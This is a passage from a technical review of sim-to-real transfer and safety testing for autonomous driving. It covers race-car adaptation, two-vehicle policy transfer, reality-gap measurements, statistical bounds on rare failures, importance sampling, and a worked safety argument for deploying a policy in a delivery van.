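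| Stage | Earlier real driving | First success | Successful episodes | Best valid time | Average of each episode's largest excursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min | Episode 5 | 3 of 8 | None | 1.53 m |
| 2 | 18 min | Episode 2 | 5 of 8 | 51.43 s | 0.30 m |
| 3 | 39 min | Episode 1 | 6 of 8 | 50.18 s | 0.26 m |
| 4 | 44 min | Episode 1 | 8 of 8 | 49.55 s | 0.32 m |

A time was valid only if the car finished and its excursion, the distance by which it left the track, never exceeded 1 m. A conventional controller that plans with an engineered vehicle model took 52.47 seconds, with excursions of up to 0.87 m. By the last stage, PIA was 2.9 seconds faster, and its best run stayed closer to the track.

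The first stage had three successes but no valid time, so an episode could evidently count as a success without meeting the 1 m limit. A 1.5 m excursion may do no damage on a track with run-off space, but a car that strayed that far from an ordinary lane could hit a kerb, a cyclist or oncoming traffic.

Ten of the 32 episodes failed, all before the final stage, in which all eight succeeded. An operator who adapted a road car this way would need a safe place for such failures to happen. Eight successes are also too few to rule out a considerable failure rate. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, however. If the chance of success had been the same in the first and last stages, and the episodes were independent, a shift at least as extreme as the one from 3 to 8 successes would occur about 1% of the time.

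Real driving made up only 1.13% of the pretraining data before the fourth stage, which implies about 64 hours of simulated driving alongside the 44 minutes of real driving. To check whether the simulated data was necessary, the team tried PIA with real data alone. The car drove erratically, and they ended the run early for safety. This is good evidence that so little real driving is not enough by itself. The team reports no test in which an agent pretrained only in simulation drives the physical car, so it remains unclear how much the first 11 minutes contributed.

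All four stages used the same car, track and surface, with no opponents. The results show that PIA can adjust to a physical car that its simulators model imperfectly. A second physical car would be a further test, in which the 44 minutes from the first car might help or mislead the agent.

A person who steps in during learning can prevent an accident but can also distort what the agent learns. Duckietown describes a student project by Jan Steinmüller in which small robot cars learned to follow a lane while a safety layer restricted their actions. The layer reduced unsafe actions and sped up learning, but a person still had to intervene at times. The agent received no signal that someone had moved the robot, so it could learn that its own last action had returned the robot to safety. Logging each intervention as a failure would avoid this, much as Kendall and colleagues' distance reward did.

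### One policy in two cars

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed policy in two physical cars. The policy had trained for a billion simulated steps on a bicycle model with the first car's wheelbase. The simulation used flat maps divided into drivable, semi-drivable and non-drivable cells. On the road, another network converted camera and laser-scanner (LiDAR) data into the same kind of map.

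During each drive of the physical car, a computer runs the simulated car from training. The policy steers the simulated car, and separate controllers make the physical car follow it. If the physical car is heavy and slow to respond, the controllers compensate, and the policy still drives a car that behaves as it did in training.

The technique comes from Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. One controller steers the physical car towards the simulated car's path. Another sets its acceleration to

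$$a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{virtual}} + 1.5\,\Delta s + 1.0\,\Delta v$$

where $\Delta s$ is how far the physical car is behind its target position in metres, and $\Delta v$ is how much too slow it is in metres per second. The target is the place where the simulated car was 0.1 seconds earlier. If the physical car is 0.2 m behind and 0.1 m/s too slow, it accelerates by an extra 0.4 m/s². If it falls too far behind, the simulated car waits, and if it gets ahead, the simulated car takes two steps at once.

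On a paved 1.9 km route at up to 40 km/h, the physical car deviated sideways from the simulated path by 2.9 cm on average and 18.5 cm at most. This accuracy requires that the physical car can make the same movements as the simulated one. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail in extreme conditions such as drifting, and suggest restarting the simulated car from the physical car's position when the two get too far apart. On ice, restarting would stop the controllers from trying to follow an impossible path, but it wouldn't help the car turn.

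For *MILER*, each car was to drive three laps of a 3.0 km test track with hairpin bends, trees, containers, construction barriers, gravel and tall grass.

| | First car (MuCAR-4) | Second car (MuCAR-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase | 2.60 m | 2.86 m |
| Mass | 1.8 t | 2.5 t |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry | Evening, rain |
| Highest speed | 33.6 km/h | 32.5 km/h |
| Average distance from the suggested route | 0.96 m | 1.06 m |
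| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.19 m/s² | 2.19 m/s² |
| Result | Three full rounds | Stopped in the third round |

The cars covered 17.3 km without human intervention, about 0.7 km short of the planned total. In its third round, the heavier car stopped at a gap it had driven through in the second. Rain and darkness probably caused the perception system to mark too much of the gap as blocked. The cars also had different camera positions, steering limits and low-level controllers, so differences between their drives can't be attributed to mass or wheelbase alone.

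To separate some of these causes, the researchers drove both cars along a simpler 1.8 km route. When each car used its own sensors, their paths were 12.4 cm apart on average and their speeds differed by 0.32 m/s. When both used the same prepared map instead, the differences fell to 7.8 cm and 0.15 m/s. Over half of the difference in speed therefore came from differences in sensing rather than in how the cars moved.

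The heavier car was also tested with the policy's commands applied directly, without the simulated car in between. It sometimes oscillated or reacted late, and on the test track it missed the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle. Its 10% longer wheelbase can't fully explain this, since that increases the turning radius by only 10% at the same steering angle. Delays in the steering and drivetrain are more likely causes. The published account includes no such test in the lighter car, which would have shown whether the policy could drive directly when the wheelbase matched the one used in training.

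These trials are good evidence that a suitable controller can keep a moderate change of vehicle from affecting the policy. They are weaker evidence about cars near their limits, because the training deliberately kept the simulated car less capable than either physical one. A sideways acceleration of 2.19 m/s² is less than a third of what the worst tyres in Sisask and colleagues' simulator could provide. If a car couldn't match the simulated one, for example because of an extreme load or worn-out brakes, the controllers couldn't make up the difference.

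### Why accurate prediction is not enough

PIA and *MILER* both use imperfect simulators. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, whose ice test appeared earlier, shows that a simulator's accuracy in predicting the car's motion can be a misleading measure of how good it is for training.

The researchers wanted to reproduce the physics of BeamNG, a detailed driving simulator, at a higher speed, because training directly in it ran at about 2 steps per second. They recorded eight hours of human driving in BeamNG and trained models to imitate its physics. These *distilled* models ran at about 6,000 steps per second. The researchers compared a bicycle model, a Transformer network that could learn any pattern in the data, and a network constrained by the equations of tyres and drivetrains. They then trained a policy in each model and tested it in BeamNG on a dry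 racetrack.

| Model used for training | Error in predicted position after 1 second | Average change between steering commands, after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | 0.54 m | 0.018 |
| Physics-constrained network | 0.33 m | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 0.034 |

Steering commands range from −1 to 1, and smaller changes between them mean smoother steering. The Transformer predicted motion best but produced the jerkiest driver, and even the crude bicycle model led to smoother steering. On dry asphalt, all three policies finished the track and stayed equally close to the intended line, so they differed only in driving quality.

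The difference was more serious when the track had patches of ice. Among policies trained with ice, the one from the Transformer covered 58.7% of the track before spinning, while the one from the physics-constrained network (with an added correction for ice) covered 83.4%. Before the transfer, the Transformer's policy had done better, succeeding 39% of the time on icy turns in the distilled environments, compared with 19.5% for the other. Choosing a policy by its training score would therefore have meant picking the worse one for BeamNG.

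A possible explanation is that the policies exploited errors in the models. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong in a few situations. For example, it might give the car too much grip when the steering wheel jerks suddenly. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward, so it may find these errors and learn behavior that fails in the more detailed simulator. The equations in the physics-constrained network make such errors less likely.

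Telling the policy which surface it was on also hurt performance. The best policy covered only 28.8% of the track when it received the correct label for ice or asphalt. The researchers suggest that the label encouraged the policy to rely on the model's flawed version of ice, whereas without it the policy had to respond to the car's actual sliding. True descriptions similarly hurt the Oracle in some of Grooten and colleagues' races.

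This experiment transferred the driver between two simulators, so it measured the gap between them rather than the sim-to-real gap. But the same kind of mistake is likely to appear in a physical car, where the consequences would be worse than those of a simulated spin.

### The same test in simulation and on a physical car

Researchers can measure the sim-to-real gap directly by running the same test in simulation and on a physical car. A simulated test that is easier than the real one misses failures and creates false confidence, while a harder one leads engineers to waste time on faults that the physical car doesn't have.

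In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small physical car and a simulated copy of it. One was a network that had learned from recorded drives to steer by camera. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor, which the paper calls LiDAR, and planned a path around them. Neither used reinforcement learning. Both had to stay on a track and avoid two obstacles, in an easy layout, a hard layout and a different room.

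The experimenters also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the physical car moves but its driving system receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, the system receives data from the physical sensors with virtual objects added. The table shows the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and test | Physical car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
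|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, different room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR, different room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The physical car failed seven times and the simulated car five times, but never in the same test, so simulation predicted none of the real failures. The simulated and physical outcomes agreed in 17 of 29 runs (59%). This rate doesn't depend on how the runs are paired, because the simulated runs within each row all ended the same way. Predicting success every time would have been right in 22 of the 29 runs (76%).

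These percentages describe one small car in six situations, some of which the researchers deliberately made difficult, so they are not general error rates for driving simulators. The pattern of failures is more informative. With simulated images, the camera system left the track even when the physical car was doing the driving, so the images must have been the problem. The network had been trained on real images, and the simulated ones differed from them. An agent trained on simulated images would have the reverse problem and might look safer in simulation than on the road.

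In the hard layout, the LiDAR system failed because it misjudged where the obstacles were. When the experimenters gave its planner the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the physical car. The average difference between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. A simulator such as Gigaflow, which gives the policy the positions of other vehicles directly, would not reveal such failures, however accurately it modelled the car's motion.

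The simulated car's motion was inaccurate too. Given the same left-turn commands, the physical car followed a circle of 1.79 m radius, while the simulated car's circle was about 0.8 m tighter. For right turns, the difference was 0.16 m. The physical car steered unevenly, and the simulator had probably been tuned on right turns. These errors caused little trouble here because the system kept correcting its path at low speed. Errors in the car's response can matter more at higher speed, as *MILER*'s missed curve shows.

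Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in all six tests. In the hard layout, the LiDAR system's collisions happened at the same obstacle, although it left the track at slightly different places. The method needs a physical car and a tracked test area, so it can't replace millions of simulated drives. It can check a sample of them, including some that were safe in simulation, because checking only simulated failures would never reveal the failures that the simulator missed.

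An earlier comparison, *Mind the Gap!* by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), tested lane-keeping systems on a small physical car and its digital copy. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical car. They survey 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, most of which try to reduce it, while 56 aim only to measure it. Vehicle motion is the (less studied) subject of 37 studies, compared with 105 for perception. Although 94% of the studies report some measurement or validation, making a simulator more realistic in one respect doesn't establish, according to the survey, that its test verdicts will match those on the road.

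Small cars are popular in such tests because they are cheap to crash, but the results may not carry over to full-size vehicles. Only one of the 235 studies examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute. Paired tests that change the vehicle are similarly scarce. *MILER* used two full-size cars but reported no matching simulated rounds for each, while Lambertenghi and colleagues matched their simulations to a single small car. Running two physical cars and a simulated copy of each on the same route would show whether a simulator can predict which car is more likely to fail.

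## How much testing rare failures require

Remonda and colleagues' race car succeeded in all eight episodes of its last stage, so its measured failure rate was zero. But a car that fails one time in ten has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight, which means the true failure rate could have been well above zero. The number of trials determines how high that rate could plausibly be.

### The limit after a test without failures

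Suppose that a car fails each trial with probability $p$, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't change the chances in the next. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a test without failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

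The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For the eight successful episodes, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 31%. For 30 trials, the number of test drives Zhang and colleagues used for their catastrophe totals, the limit would be 9.5% even if no drive had ended in a crash. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

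If the car does fail in some trials, the limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Failures observed | Limit after 8 trials | Limit after 30 trials | Limit after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 9.5% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 47% | 14.9% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 60% | 19.5% | 0.63% |

A tester who wanted a limit of 1% and saw one failure in 299 trials might extend the test to 473 trials, where one failure gives the same limit. This is slightly too lenient, because a car with a true failure rate of 1% then gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Testers should therefore fix the number of trials in advance.

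### From trials to miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to road deaths by treating every mile as a trial. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the probability of a mile without a death was $R = 1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

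without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. According to Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but that means putting thousands of cars on the road before the evidence exists. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

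The next table repeats the calculation with other rates.

| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US deaths, 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| US deaths, 2025 (projected) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |
| US reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million |

The more recent death rates, from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, change the required distance only modestly. The distance also depends on who counts the deaths. For the first half of 2026, Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 294 million miles of testing. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly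 in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12, which requires 267 million miles.

Less severe crashes are common enough to study in a few million miles, but comparing their rates takes more care. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, points out that police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A test fleet counts how often its own vehicles crash, so 3.3 is the fair benchmark. Using it instead of 1.9 lowers the required test distance from 1.6 million to 0.9 million miles.

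The required mileage depends even more on location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Showing that a driver matches the human rate therefore takes about 8 million failure-free miles in San Francisco and 30 million in Phoenix.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company's published percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. With three observed crashes, the upper limit on the expected number is 7.75, still less than a seventh of the human figure. This is strong evidence of a difference, although Waymo did the analysis itself and the human benchmark excludes freeways.

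Smaller improvements are much harder to demonstrate. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the lower rate of the driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The two constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a death rate 20% below the human rate, the formula gives 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about 500 years to drive.

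Earlier evidence can reduce the test distance required. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it is 2. By Bayes' rule, 100 million miles without a death would reduce the probability of the higher rate to 2.4%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall only to 18%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes responses to Kalra and Paddock that use conservative Bayesian inference, a simplified form of this reasoning that avoids overestimating safety. The starting belief still needs supporting evidence, and simulation is an obvious source.

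### Why simulated miles do not fill the gap

Simulating 275 million miles at the speed of Gigaflow's training run would take less than three days and cost less than $2,300. However, the resulting bound on the failure rate would apply only to the simulator's distribution of situations. For example, Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km between incidents comes from traffic made up of cautious copies of one policy.

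An error in the simulator's physics can affect every simulated drive in the same way. Suppose a policy takes the 14.2 m bend from the earlier friction example at 9.5 m/s. If the lowest friction coefficient in the simulation is 0.7, the car can take the bend at up to 9.9 m/s, so it gets through every time. After 10,000 drives, the calculated upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. But if the real tyres have a coefficient of 0.6, the highest speed for the bend is 9.1 m/s, and the real car runs wide every time. Another million simulated drives would lower the calculated limit without revealing the error.

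Repeating the same map creates a similar problem. Driving ten corners 1,000 times each measures a policy's failure rate precisely on those corners. But if the policy always passes or always fails a given corner, the 10,000 drives provide only ten trials of how it handles new corners. Even if it passes all ten, its failure rate on new corners could still be as high as 26%.

When an operator judges a training method, each training run counts as one trial. If three runs all produce good drivers, up to 63% of future runs could still produce bad ones.

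### Testing dangerous cases more often

Even with an accurate simulator, a tester who samples cars as they occur on the road spends most drives on cars that rarely fail. *Importance sampling* makes better use of the drives. The tester picks dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each result a weight that corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the car fails in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate on the road is then

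$$\sum_x p(x)f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

where the tester draws the cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$.

In an invented fleet, 1% of drives are in very wide cars and 0.1% are in cars with very low grip. The tester gives each of these groups 40% of 10,000 simulated drives.

| Car | Share on the road, $p$ | Share in the test, $q$ | Weight, $p/q$ | Failures in the test | Weighted failures |
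|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 20% | 4.945 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 |
| Very wide | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 80 of 4,000 | 2 |
| Low grip | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 800 of 4,000 | 2 |

The cars fail in 8.8% of the test drives, but after weighting, the estimated failure rate on the road is 0.04%. If the tester had sampled 10,000 drives in their natural proportions, about ten would have had low grip, and the cars would have failed in about four of the 10,000. The standard error would then be about half the estimate. Importance sampling reduces it to about 6%, which natural sampling would need about 750,000 drives to match.

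This precision assumes that ordinary cars never fail, which 2,000 drives cannot establish. Their failure rate could be as high as 0.15%, nearly four times the estimate for the whole fleet. One failure in an ordinary car would add 4.945 weighted failures and more than double the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester already knows roughly where failures occur. It also requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever the car might fail. If the test includes no cars that are both wide and low on grip, the estimate omits those cars' crashes, however common they are on the road.

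A wrong $p(x)$ is harder to detect. Suppose low grip actually affects 1% of drives instead of 0.1%, because many owners put off replacing worn tyres. The true failure rate is then 1% × 2% + 1% × 20% = 0.22%, more than five times the estimate. More test drives would only make the wrong estimate more precise, because the error is in the weights. Correcting it requires measuring how often low grip occurs on the road.

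### Training the traffic to be dangerous

The best-known use of this idea for driving is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), in which Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic rather than the car under test. The other cars learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and the natural probabilities $p$ came from recorded human driving. Feng and colleagues reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

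A drive consists of many decisions, so its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}$$

If other cars cut in at 0.1% of opportunities on the road and 50% in the test, a crash after one cut-in has a weight of about 0.002. Changing the probabilities at every step would make the weights unstable. If the ratio of road probability to test probability is either 0.9 or 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the product can be anything from 0.00003 to almost 14,000, so one crash could dominate the estimate. It is therefore better to change the traffic's behaviour only at the few moments when it matters. Feng and colleagues' training method similarly removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the critical ones, so the network learned from the rare dangerous situations.

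*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang, Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to test the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe. From about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test facility, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

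They also checked the traffic model behind $p(x)$. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is a useful check, but errors in different situations can cancel out in a total. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds and waiting times to compare with the simulation.

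Measuring a crash rate as high as Autoware's doesn't really require accelerated testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which Autoware would produce in roughly 32,000 ordinary miles. A car that crashed as rarely as a human driver would need 32 million miles. Accelerated testing is therefore more useful for good drivers, though they are also harder to make crash.

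Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so their estimate leaves out perception failures. The rare cases in this research are mostly manoeuvres by other road users. Using the method to test a change of vehicle would require a separate $p(x)$ for widths, loads, tyre conditions and their combinations.

The team also tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software on a physical track, where it passed all ten cases. Even if these had been independent random trials, a failure rate of 26% would remain possible. But the team chose the cases to cover several levels of risk, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate on the road. They presented the test only as a demonstration of the procedure.

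### When the agent keeps learning

All these calculations give a failure rate for one fixed driver. An agent that updates its weights after every drive is a slightly different driver each time, with its own failure probability $p_i$ in drive $i$. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, the chance of $n$ drives without a failure is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar{p})^n$$

provided that the $p_i$ are fixed in advance and the drives are independent. The zero-failure limit then still holds for the average, but not for any particular drive. If Remonda and colleagues' car had a 90% chance of failing in the first of its eight final episodes and no chance of failing in the others, it would still have had a 10% chance of eight successes. The test can't rule out such a risky start. In practice, what the agent learns also depends on the results of earlier drives, which makes even the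 average harder to interpret.

Combining results from different stages of learning can hide both progress and danger. The race car's overall failure rate was 31%, but in the first stage it failed in five of eight episodes. The overall rate therefore understates the danger in that stage, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the car fails after training.

An update can also make an agent worse. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 drives without a failure, and an update then raises its failure rate to 2%. It still has a 36% chance of completing the next 50 drives without a failure. If it does, pooling all 1,050 drives gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.29%, about a seventh of the true rate. The 50 drives since the update give a limit of 5.8%, which is looser but valid for the current agent.

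Fixed weights don't guarantee a constant failure rate either. SPARC starts each episode with an empty history, and Kwon and colleagues' shield operates without its error margin for the first 100 steps. If an agent is most likely to crash while it is still inferring how the car behaves, the number of starts matters more than the distance. A thousand trips of 1 km cover the same distance as ten trips of 100 km but test the start 100 times as often.

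If an agent must learn in each new vehicle, the tester can treat the whole adaptation period as one trial. Each trial starts from the same trained weights in a newly sampled car, and any crash before the end of the period counts as a failure. This measures the risk of giving the agent a new car, even though the agent's failure rate changes from drive to drive. Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times. Even if none of those runs had included a crash, the upper limit on this risk would be 26%, and lowering it to 5% would take 59 crash-free adaptations.

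Once learning ends, the operator can freeze the weights and test that version separately. Later software changes raise the same problem. Waymo assesses each software release before deployment, but its published crash rates combine miles driven over time, so they describe the service's record better than the latest release. After Liu and colleagues reported a fault that had left the car stuck at a roundabout, Autoware's developers fixed it, so the measured crash rate applies to the version before the fix. Confirming even a large improvement takes a lot of driving. If an update halved the crash rate of a car that had previously matched the US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require about 6.5 million miles to confirm the improvement, with no further updates along the way.

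## From simulator results to a claim about deployment safety

Suppose a delivery company has a driving policy that trained on simulated cars between 1.6 and 2.0 m wide, and wants to use it in a van that is 2.2 m wide. The company widens the simulated car to 2.2 m and runs 1,000 right turns, in which the policy never touches the edge of the road. It would like to conclude that the van is safe enough to deliver parcels. That follows only if every statement in this list is true:

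- Touching the edge of the road is a good stand-in for real harm.
- The test covers every difference between the van and the training cars that matters.
- The simulator is accurate in the situations where the van might fail.
- The policy in the van is the one that made the simulated turns.
- Failures are rare enough, given how much the van will drive.

If the company were 90% sure of each statement, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were true. Simulating more turns would increase its confidence only in the last statement.

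### Whether the label matches the harm

The test counts touching the boundary as a catastrophe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, uses a different definition for the crashes that manufacturers must report. It defines a "critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the automated system is engaged and in which someone needs medical assistance, the damage exceeds a threshold or an airbag deploys.

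A van that brushes a kerb at walking pace fails the width test, even though it causes no critical occurrence. The test can also be passed by a van that swings into the oncoming lane to get round the corner when nothing is coming, or by one that reverses in the middle of the junction, as Zhang and colleagues' cautious agent sometimes did. A simulation without cyclists can't show whether the van would hit one.

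The company could support the label by adding other road users to the simulator and recording what the van hit and how fast it was going. It could then check whether policies that touch the boundary more often also have serious collisions more often. If they don't, the number of touches is the wrong thing to minimise.

### What else changes in a van

A width test shows whether this policy leaves enough room for a wider body at the tested corners, but the van differs from the training cars in more than width.

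| Difference | What the width test leaves open | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Whether the van stops in time when full | Braking tests with the van empty and loaded |
| Blind spots | Whether the van detects a child beside it | Objects placed around the real van |
| Sensor placement | Whether the policy judges distances correctly from a higher position | Recordings from the van's own sensors |
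| Other drivers | Whether they follow, overtake or cut in differently | Recorded traffic around vans |

The EU regulation makes it possible to work out what a heavy load could do. It requires a driverless vehicle to avoid hitting a car that cuts in front of it, as long as the time to collision at that moment is above a minimum. The regulation's table of minimum times agrees with the formula

$$T_{\min} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

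where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how much faster the driverless vehicle is travelling, $\beta$ is its strongest braking, $\rho$ is the time it takes to start braking and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. If the van is 60 km/h faster than the car that cuts in, the minimum is 1.64 s, or a gap of 27 m.

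Suppose the van weighs 2 tonnes empty and 3.5 tonnes full, and its brakes supply at most 17,500 N. It can slow down at 8.75 m/s² when empty but only 5 m/s² when full, so the time it needs rises to 1.92 s and the gap it needs rises to 32 m. If a car cuts in 30 m ahead and keeps its speed, the empty van avoids it comfortably. The full van, braking as hard as it can, hits the car at a relative speed of about 16 km/h. A width test that keeps the training cars' brakes and mass would not reveal this.

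Blind spots depend on the shape of the vehicle as well as its sensors. If the van and a car were boxes with a single sensor 30 cm above the centre of each roof, the roof's edge would block the view of anything low and close. A child 1 m tall would be out of sight within 1.5 m of the side of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and within 5.5 m of the side of the van, which is 2.5 m high. The company can fit extra sensors low on the van's sides, but a simulator that gives the policy the positions of other road users directly can't show whether those sensors are needed.

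Sensor height also affects how the policy interprets what the sensor detects. From a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, a point 20 m ahead appears about 4 degrees below the horizon, while from 2.5 m it appears about 7 degrees below. A network that learned to judge distance from this angle at 1.5 m would, with the camera at 2.5 m, place the point only 12 m away. It might then brake for no reason, and a driver close behind could hit the van.

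The reactions of other drivers are the hardest of these differences to test. A driver behind a van can't see the road ahead of it, so they may hang back or pull out to look. In a self-play simulator, the copies of the policy react to a van only in ways that training rewarded. The company would need recordings of human drivers around vans to tell whether the copies react realistically.

### Accuracy near the limit

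A simulator can predict the van's path well on average and still be wrong at the corner where the van comes closest to the kerb. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' paired tests, simulation predicted none of the physical failures. For the van, the useful test compares simulated and real turns on tight corners, with a full load and on a wet road. Gentle driving on a dry test track would provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy when the tyres start to slide.

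The company can also use the simulator's measured errors to reinterpret the test. Suppose it drives the real van through a sample of the turns and finds that the simulated van's position is wrong by up to 15 cm. In 940 of the 1,000 simulated turns, the van stayed at least 15 cm from the edge, so these still count as passes if the sample was representative. In the other 60, the real van might have touched the edge. Those 60 turns are the most worth repeating with the real van, but a report of "no failures in 1,000 turns" would not identify them.

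### Whether the van has the same driver

Even if the policy's weights are identical in the simulator and the van, the rest of the system may differ. When Gigaflow's drivers achieved their long drives between incidents, they made 15 decisions per second, and each was given vehicle dimensions 10 cm larger on every side than the true ones. A company that copied the weights but left out the extra 10 cm would be running a driver that nobody had tested. The same is true if the van's computer is slower, since at 10 m/s an extra delay of 0.2 s lets the van travel another 2 m before it responds.

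To support this part of the argument, the company can record the exact software version, settings, decision rate and low-level controllers used in the test, and compare them with those in the van. If the van continues to learn, this record is out of date after the first update, and the company would have to test whole adaptation periods instead, as described in the previous section.

### How rare is rare enough

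Even if everything else holds, 1,000 turns without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, as calculated in the previous section. A van that makes 200 such turns a day could therefore touch the edge of the road about three times in five days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of touching the edge, so how rare failures need to be depends on what is labeled a failure.

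The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, derived from EU accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The fair comparison for a delivery van is therefore a human-driven van on similar rounds, rather than the average car.

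The company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence, from driving data alone, that the death rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 1,500 vans working ten hours a day would take five and a half years to drive that long.

### What a width test is good for

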